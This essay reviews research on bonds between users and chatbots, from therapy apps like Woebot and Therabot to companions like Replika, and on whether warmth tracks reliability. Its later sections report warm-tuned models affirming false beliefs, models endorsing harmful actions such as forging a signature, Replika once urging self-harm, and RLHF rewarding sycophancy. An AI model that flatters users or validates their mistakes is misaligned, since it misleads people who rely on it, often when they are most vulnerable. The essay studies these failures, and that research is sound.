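When researchers first studied them, Woebot and Wysa were chatbots of an earlier generation, which classified what a user typed or selected and chose a reply that staff had written in advance. Within five days of installing the app, Woebot's users rated the alliance at 3.36 out of 5 on average and the bond at 3.84. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) reported an average alliance of 3.64 and a bond of 3.98 among 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Both teams pointed out that earlier studies of cognitive behavioural therapy with human therapists had found bonds of about 4.0 in individual treatment and 3.8 in groups.

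These comparisons are weak evidence because nobody had randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a therapist, and the chatbot samples were heavily self-selected. About a fifth of eligible new Woebot users completed the questionnaires. The Wysa study invited 67,215 people and analysed fewer than 2 per cent of them, partly because it admitted only those with symptoms. People who dislike a chatbot on the first day are also unlikely to stay and answer twelve questions about it. All five of the Woebot study's authors worked for Woebot's maker, which did not share the data, and Wysa's maker employed some of the Wysa study's authors.

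The timing is also odd, because patients in the human comparison rated their therapists after several weeks of treatment, whereas the chatbots received similar scores in under a week. The chatbots may have been unusually good at forming bonds, or the score may depend mainly on friendliness, which a user can judge at once. Answers to individual statements fit the second explanation better. Users of both chatbots agreed more strongly that the chatbot liked them than that they were clearer about how they might be able to change. The average ratings for these two statements were 3.89 and 2.53 for Woebot, and 3.72 and 2.92 for Wysa. When 226 of Wysa's users answered again three days later, their ratings had not changed significantly.

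Some users seem to form a bond partly because the advice works. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, had 26 university students use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, keep diaries and give weekly interviews. Eighteen said they had formed at least a light bond with one of the chatbots. Their reasons included how effective they found the advice, as the tracking hypothesis would predict. They also included a casual way of talking, freedom from judgement, and whether the chatbot or the student led the conversation, none of which depends on the quality of the advice.

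A better-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that generates its own replies, with people who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to a summary by C4TBH, a Dartmouth research centre that studies technology and behavioural health, participants with access to Therabot improved significantly more than a comparison group at both four and eight weeks. On average, they used it for about six hours and rated the alliance at 3.59. Their ratings were much more spread out than Woebot's or Wysa's, with a standard deviation of 1.27 against about 0.8. An average close to that of human therapists can therefore include a good number of people who felt little alliance.

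In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the trial, compares its results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial had no group with a human therapist. Jacobson hoped future trials would include one, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). In the same article, John Torous, a psychiatrist not involved in the trial, called the bond with Therabot promising because the alliance is one of the best predictors of how well psychotherapy works.

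The Therabot researchers had both alliance ratings and symptom scores but did not report whether participants with a stronger alliance improved more. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), a later trial of a generative chatbot, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. A trial like this that also measured the alliance with each chatbot could show whether people bond more strongly with the one that helps them more.

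### The CanRelax study

The most careful test so far of whether an alliance with a chatbot predicts health used a scripted chatbot called Lumy. Lumy is part of CanRelax, an app that offers relaxation and mindfulness exercises to people with cancer. It coaches users weekly and, every two weeks, helps them decide how many exercises to do. To build a strong bond, the designers had Lumy use people's nicknames, express empathy and celebrate their achievements. An earlier randomised trial had shown that the app reduced distress.

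In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) analysed 117 users of the intervention, most of them women and many with breast cancer. They measured the alliance in week 4 and distress in week 10. Average distress, on a 0-to-45 scale of anxiety and depression, fell from 16.2 to 11.9 over the ten weeks. Users rated the bond highest and the tasks lowest, as with the two older chatbots.

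| Chatbot | People rating it | Bond | Agreement on goals | Agreement on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.99 |
| Wysa | 1,205 | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.33 |
| Lumy (CanRelax) | 117 | 4.04 | 3.46 | 2.79 |

Schläpfer and colleagues then calculated partial correlations between alliance and later distress, adjusting for sex, age, initial distress and initial hopes for the app. A negative correlation means that people with a better alliance tended to end up less distressed. The correlation was −0.18 for the alliance as a whole (margin of error −0.35 to 0.00), −0.20 for tasks (−0.37 to −0.01) and −0.19 for goals (−0.37 to −0.01). For the bond it was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero (−0.27 to 0.09).

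The overall figure is close to the 0.22 that researchers have found for alliances early in human therapy. So an alliance with a fairly simple program can predict recovery weakly, about as well as an early alliance with a therapist does.

The difference between the bond and the other two parts is less certain than it looks. If 100 people rated the tasks above the middle score, a correlation of −0.20 would put about 56 of them in the less distressed half in week 10, and a correlation of −0.10 would put about 53 there. A study of 117 people can't reliably distinguish these correlations, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. The team had also planned a firm test only of the whole alliance and treated the analyses of its parts as exploratory. The study included only 19 men, so the results for men are too uncertain to interpret.

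The contrast is worth taking seriously because others have found it too. Schläpfer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of internet treatments with some human guidance, in which agreement on tasks generally predicted outcome better than the bond did. They also cite two studies of unguided internet programs, one for depression and one for tinnitus, in which agreement on tasks was the strongest predictor. None of these earlier studies tested a generative chatbot.

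One explanation they offer is a ceiling effect. At least a quarter of CanRelax users gave Lumy the highest possible bond score. If some of them felt a much stronger bond than others, the questionnaire could not record the difference or show whether it predicted anything. This is probably part of the explanation, but bond scores still varied more than task scores across the whole group, so the ceiling did not remove all the variation.

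They also suggest that a bond may result from early improvement instead of causing later improvement. This explains less, because people who improve early usually finish better off, so a bond produced by early improvement ought to predict the outcome rather well. Their third suggestion is that confidence in their own ability to cope is what helps people, and that this has more to do with goals and tasks than with liking a chatbot. That seems plausible for an app meant mainly to get people to practise relaxing. People are more likely to do the exercises if they agree that the exercises suit their problem, but they could be fond of Lumy and enjoy the Monday chat without doing the breathing exercises.

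Of the 277 available records, 160 lacked the data needed for the analysis, and people who found the app useless may have been more likely to drop out. Hopeful users also reported better alliances, as Frank would have expected, but the correlation remained after the team adjusted for hope.

A more basic limit applies to both CanRelax and Woebot. All 117 people rated the same program, as if one therapist had treated them all. Differences in their bonds came from the users and their individual experiences with the app, and could not reflect one program being more trustworthy than another. To learn whether a bond reflects anything about the system, researchers have to compare bonds with different systems, or change one system and see whether the bond changes.

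### Making the same model warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues did change the system, although they varied its manner and left its accuracy alone. The direction they had identified in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which a language model turns text, is called a steering vector. During a conversation they added some multiple of it to the activations:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

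With λ at +1, the model was at its warmest and claimed to have feelings and experiences. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. A written instruction to be friendly would have given less control, because a participant could have overridden it by asking the model to get to the point. In a check with 297 people, raters saw relationship-seeking rise steadily with λ, while the coherence of the replies stayed about the same.

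In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics, and gave some of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one, on scales from 0 to 100.

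| What participants rated | Average difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How likeable the model was | +5.4 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |

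Participants preferred a moderately warm model (λ = 0.5) to a warmer one (λ = 1), and attachment was also strongest at λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was as relationship-seeking as λ = 0.28, so making such a model somewhat warmer would move it towards the level participants found most appealing.

The effect on reliance was small. The measure covered both whether people had acted on the model's advice or used its information and whether they had wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. The topic of conversation had about three times as large an effect as the model's manner. People who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who talked about politics, and the gap widened over the month.

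The bond also changed over the four weeks. In the first session the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. The feeling of being understood declined with every version, and fastest with the warm ones. This looks a little like tracking, as if users were slowly discounting friendliness that brought them nothing extra. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same period, and faster with the warm versions. Whether the bond seems to have faded or grown therefore depends on which of these two feelings is measured.

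Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", as when someone picks up a phone dozens of times a day but enjoys it less and less. They classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person fell into this group for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one for every 11. These are patterns in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses of dependence. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

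Since people may exaggerate their feelings in questionnaires, the team also let participants choose at the end to spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44 per cent did. People who had talked to the model for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to it once. This suggests they weren't only being polite, although the team had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. On average, however, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Many said goodbye to the coldest version, and about one in six of them felt worse afterwards.

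None of this made people measurably better off. Participants felt slightly more cheerful just after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warm and cold versions did not differ in their effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who had discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so the most likely harm was losing time they could have spent on something more useful.

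The Therabot trial is consistent with this. Its participants had psychiatric symptoms and talked to a system built to treat them, while Kirk's were a cross-section of British adults who chatted briefly with a general-purpose model. The two trials suggest that a therapy chatbot can help people who need treatment, and that extra warmth alone does little for everyone else. Neither trial tested whether people would notice wrong advice.

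### When a companion changes overnight

The strongest reactions to a change in a chatbot's manner have come from people who had not agreed to any experiment. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adults in other countries, and some took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and flattered users less.

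*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of these two updates by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They classified 54,861 Reddit forum posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed such loss, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

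People who post on these forums are probably more enthusiastic than most users, and upset people have more reason to post after an update than satisfied ones. De Freitas also notes that posts are not clinical assessments. His figures show that many users grieved, but not the proportion of all users who did.

In therapy, the two people involved in a rupture can talk about it. Here a company had altered the chatbot, which could neither explain the decision nor reverse it, so users had to negotiate with the company. Some ChatGPT users did so publicly under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI gave in and restored access to the old model. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, a researcher who analysed 1,482 of their posts compared their experience to grief for a dead friend. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026),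 in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, argue that companies should prepare for such endings and report that no platform had deliberately designed one. They found that people's reactions depended on whom they held responsible, whether they thought the loss was final and how human the companion seemed to them.

The GPT-5 protest poses a problem for the tracking hypothesis. If the new model flattered people less, it had become more trustworthy in at least one respect, yet many users' bonds with it broke. Those users may also have lost something practical, such as a style of answer that suited their work, and forum posts don't separate that loss from the broken bond. But the speed of the reaction shows that users notice a change of manner within days. They probably wouldn't notice as quickly if a chatbot's advice on drug interactions got worse while its manner stayed the same.

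### Apologies that only give way

Smaller ruptures occur within conversations. With the scripted chatbots, the usual problem was that the program did not understand what users meant. Fifteen people in the Wysa study complained about this in the chat, with remarks such as "You don't get it". A scripted program could frustrate users, but their objections did not change the exercises clinicians had written.

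A generative chatbot can answer any complaint, which brings a different risk. Suppose a man asks one to help him drink less, and they agree that he will report his drinks every evening. On Friday he tells it to stop nagging. The chatbot may apologise warmly, tell him he knows himself best and never mention the drinks again. In a questionnaire that night, he could truthfully say that they agreed on goals and tasks.

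Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, think that current systems typically give way like this. They argue that an apparent bond with a chatbot is only a perception of being on the same side, and that apparent agreement on goals comes from the chatbot mirroring whatever the user wants. Real therapy needs someone who will challenge the patient and then repair the strain. They propose three levels of relationship with an AI system: informational, supportive and transformational. At the supportive level, the system responds with sympathy and consistently avoids confrontation, and users show no sign of resisting it. They consider this level the most dangerous, because a user may by then have become attached to a system that approves of self-destructive behaviour. They would compare the relationship to an alliance with a therapist only at the transformational level, which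 they say no current system has reached.

They cite some evidence for part of this and support the rest only by argument. In one comparison of written replies, raters judged chatbots to be more empathetic than human psychotherapists, but the therapists asked more clarifying questions and explored more of the patterns causing trouble. They also think systems could reach the transformational level in time, since some developers are already working to make chatbots less eager to please.

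*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports a survey of people who use chatbots for this purpose. About four in five respondents found the conversations helpful, while 11 per cent reported negative experiences, including feeling misunderstood and being flattered. People with stronger alliances with the chatbots used them more often (a correlation of 0.26), but frequent use could just as easily strengthen an alliance as result from one.

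### Attachment, addiction and comfort

Reports of grief and sadness at parting have led some researchers to describe these bonds as attachment or even addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors, who compared the evidence with stricter definitions. In attachment theory, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when distressed, feeling secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffering when apart. Addiction means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite real harm. The review covered 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies had not demonstrated either attachment or addiction.

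The review judges only whether attachment and addiction have been proven, so some users may still be attached or addicted. It was also small and not meant to be exhaustive, and its authors had lost the detailed records of their first search. Kirk's trial provides some evidence of distress at separation, which is part of the review's definition of attachment. Another part is using the chatbot as a refuge, as people do when they turn to one on a bad night. The hardest part to show would be that a chatbot gives people the confidence to go out and explore, and Kirk's trial, which found no gain in social health, offers no sign of it.

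Other reviewers are more willing to see a problem. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' anger and grief over the loss of role-play in Replika to withdrawal, but accepts that clinicians could not diagnose it as withdrawal. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* finds that many studies use the language of behavioural addiction even though no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. The dispute is partly about thresholds, because counting grief after a loss as withdrawal would also class most people as addicted to their friends.

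*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence on it. Another study in Dolan's article found that people who tend to worry about rejection reported stronger emotional attachment to chatbots and more problematic use of them. In psychotherapy, such people report slightly weaker alliances than others. The measures differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a chatbot that always offers reassurance may particularly suit a person who fears rejection.

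Many users still say that these bonds help them. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the app. De Freitas, who documented the grief after updates, thinks that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found mixed effects in how Replika users wrote on Reddit. They expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, but also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Its 15 interviews included accounts of comfort, practising social skills and over-reliance.

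Scientific American describes a researcher's analysis of posts about an early version of Replika, from before it used sophisticated language models. Many users praised it for supporting them through mental illness, and several called it better than their real friends because it listened and did not judge. The same posts included conversations in which Replika told one user to self-harm and agreed with another that suicide would be a good thing. The company later said that it had trained its models to respond more safely. At the time, a user who had only discussed her day at work with Replika could have felt a strong and comforting bond with it, but she could not have predicted from that bond how it would respond if she were in crisis.

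## Whether warmth goes with reliability in AI systems

The Replika user had only one chatbot to judge by. A comparison of hundreds might show that warmer chatbots are usually more reliable, in which case a bond with one would be some evidence that it is trustworthy. Researchers have come closest to testing this by making models warmer and counting their mistakes.

### Training five models to be warmer

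*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions. The idea comes from social psychology, where warmth is the impression that someone means to help rather than harm. In practice, warm answers expressed empathy, used informal language and words like "we", and validated what the user had said.

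The team took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, by training them further on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions: 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The paper's headline figure is a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but on plainly worded questions the average rise was 7.4 points, with rises of 8.6 for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. That is still a large increase for models that were originally wrong 4 to 35 per cent of the time.

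The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* reports how an original model and its warm version responded when asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version suggested exploring "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified documents supported the idea of an escape.

The team also added remarks to the questions, such as that the user felt sad, or that the user believed a particular wrong answer.

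| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last figure comes from a separate calculation, in which the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points. Overall, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. The gap in accuracy grew by more than half when users expressed sadness, which is a concern because sad people may be the ones who most want a warm chatbot.

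### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning on any material can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks. In the first, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The second check adjusted for answer length, because the warm models wrote shorter answers and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. The adjustment reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

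For the third check, the team fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The conversations and the fine-tuning process alone therefore can't explain the warm models' errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Finally, the team instructed three of the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them. Errors often rose, but less than they did with warm fine-tuning, and less consistently.

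Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that a more basic comparison is missing, with a model fine-tuned on unrewritten replies. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using the original replies in one version and warm ones in another. The models trained on the original replies got worse too, often by as much as the warm ones. On multiple-choice medical questions, the two versions of each model scored within one percentage point of each other. Shi and colleagues mostly blame the mismatch between long, chatty conversations and tests made up of single factual questions.

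Their criticism is persuasive for small models, and Llama-8b's decline in the first study fits it. It is less persuasive for the larger models, which stayed accurate when trained on cold versions of the same conversations. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, which may have damaged the models more. Fine-tuning large models on unaltered replies would help settle the question.

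### Advice that people trust too much

These tests used questions with known answers, but requests for personal advice seldom have one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether models affirm what users have done. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a model that replies "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still flatters them.

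The team tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, in each of which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature. The 49 per cent figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

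Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

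People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. They rated its answers as better, trusted its ability 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Participants often called it "objective" or "fair". The tracking hypothesis predicts the opposite, that users will lose confidence in a worse adviser.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people rating a chatbot lower because it criticised them. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody could check who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to stand firm.

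One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended on whether the reply took their side, so a chatbot's tone doesn't show whether it is being sycophantic.

### How approval turns into sycophancy

If people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, training on their preferences can make chatbots more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on preferences.

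1. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The gap between two scores reflects how often raters would choose one answer over the other.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, without letting it move too far from its original behaviour.
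4. Whatever is commoner among high-scoring answers becomes commoner in the chatbot. If raters favour agreement, that includes agreeing with users who are wrong.

In an idealised form, the third step is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly the developer optimises for the score. Suppose Tom writes that ibuprofen is surely fine with his tablets, and the chatbot can agree or correct him. Before training, it agrees 20 per cent of the time. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons, that answer scores 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). After training with β at 1, the chatbot will agree 27 per cent of the time. With β at 5, it will agree 65 per cent of the time, so a mild preference among raters becomes the chatbot's usual behaviour. If the raters had instead chosen the correction 60 per cent of the time, training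 with β at 5 would have cut agreement to 3 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user or correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the team picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

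OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the company's GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

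Human raters may not be the main reason AI systems tend to agree with users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. One exception was Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. When users there made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points. Cheng's participants judged much the same kind of advice.

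Developers also use AI models to rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy and trained a small model on each. On average, these models agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on the opposite values. This modest effect shows how a developer who wanted only a supportive chatbot could get a more sycophantic one.

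Remembering the user can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, so the effect may be smaller or larger for real ones. Ana and Tom both felt understood partly because their chatbots remembered their bad sleep, and the same kind of memory may make a chatbot less likely to correct them.

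### Warmth without the extra errors

Developers may be able to avoid much of this loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues also trained their three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. With these examples, making every reply warm changed scores on the multiple-choice medical questions by no more than 2 percentage points.

Honesty fell more, as measured by a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief. The uniformly warm versions of all three models scored lower than the originals, with Llama falling from 50 to 27 per cent. Versions whose tone depended on the task (firm with false beliefs, for example, and warm in emotional support) did better than the uniformly warm ones in every case. Shi and colleagues had no neutral version of this training set for comparison, but their results suggest that uniform warmth does harm that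 retraining alone doesn't explain.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. A judge model scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for coldness, meaning a failure to properly acknowledge what the user had shared. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of conversations designed to test for it, though about two-thirds of these failures were mild.

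Telling a model to put accuracy first made it much less sycophantic but often colder. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64 to 7 per cent, while coldness rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent. The team then wrote instructions that asked for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth. These cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models they tried, without making any of them colder. In GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27 to 8 per cent. The team tuned these instructions to its own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere.

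Newer models have improved on some measures. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. In Bhattacharjee's tests without a user profile, models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2 to 48 per cent, and some Claude models had rates near the low end. But those tests used a single message, and 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded came after the first reply, so a model that corrects a user once may still give way when the user insists.

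### Whether users notice competence

Users' trust may also depend less on a chatbot's warmth than on its competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people, most of them young adults, talked to versions of Gemini 2.0 that differed in warmth and competence. Raising competence from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same increase in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, and competence had no clear effect on how human it seemed.

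This is some of the best evidence for the tracking hypothesis, but the competence was largely visible. Anyone can tell a coherent answer from a muddled one, and most of the gain in trust came between the lowest and middle levels, with only 0.3 points added between the middle and highest. Tom's chatbot gave perfectly coherent answers about ibuprofen. Cheng's participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot higher on ability, so people can mistake agreement for competence.

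### How much warmth and a record count as evidence

The key quantity in the Bayesian model is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which users bond with trustworthy systems divided by the rate at which they bond with untrustworthy ones. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows what happens when someone makes a given model warmer. It doesn't measure the likelihood ratio, because that also depends on which developers choose to make their models warmer.

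Suppose that 70 of 100 chatbots are trustworthy, and that developers make 50 of the 100 warmer, chosen at random. About 35 of those 50 will have been trustworthy before the change. If the extra warmth makes 5 of them untrustworthy, 30 of the 50 warm chatbots will be trustworthy, compared with about 35 of the other 50. The likelihood ratio for warmth is about 0.8, so a warm manner is slight evidence that a chatbot is untrustworthy. But if the developers with the best models are also the most eager to add warmth, the ratio could rise above 1, which would make warmth evidence of trustworthiness.

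Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of eight models suggest that warmth is now too common to be very informative about reliability. Seven of the models were rarely cold. A user could hardly have distinguished GPT-6 Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash by their kindness, but with ordinary instructions Gemini was more than twice as likely to be sycophantic. The coldest model, Grok 4.6, was about as sycophantic as GPT-6 Astra. The ratio for warmth that developers add in training is therefore probably close to 1, and could be above or below it.

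A record of correct answers can be much stronger evidence. Suppose trustworthy chatbots answer 95 per cent of questions about drug interactions correctly and untrustworthy ones 85 per cent. A pharmacist asks one of them 20 such questions, and all of its answers are right. This would happen 36 per cent of the time with a trustworthy chatbot and 4 per cent of the time with an untrustworthy one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 9. If the pharmacist was 70 per cent confident beforehand that the chatbot was trustworthy, she should now be about 96 per cent confident.

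Users' ratings can't replace checking a system's answers, since Cheng's participants would have given the sycophantic chatbot better reviews. The test questions should also resemble what people write, including their wrong guesses and bad moods, because many of the warm models' extra errors would not have shown up on plain questions. An update can make the results out of date within weeks. Someone who checked GPT-4o's answers in March 2025 would have been talking to a noticeably different model by the last weekend of April.

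## Whether a bond makes people easier to persuade

Few users will ask a chatbot twenty questions and check every answer, as the pharmacist did. According to the susceptibility hypothesis, the rest will believe a chatbot more readily if they are fond of it. Experiments on this question have had mixed results, partly because few gave people time to form a bond.

### Persuasion, manipulation and reliance

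Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving people, and persuadability covers susceptibility to both.

Tom can look up a trial of ibuprofen that his chatbot cites. If the chatbot invented the trial, it has manipulated him in Simon's sense. Friendliness is harder to classify. A kind tone isn't a false statement, but it gives no reason to believe a claim about kidneys, and it misleads a user who takes it as a sign that somebody cares about him. Researchers have not settled how to test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which explains the manipulation tests behind Google's Gemini 3 model card, calls the standards for such tests "still nascent".

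A chatbot may also change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to pig welfare. Signers had to give their name and email address. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

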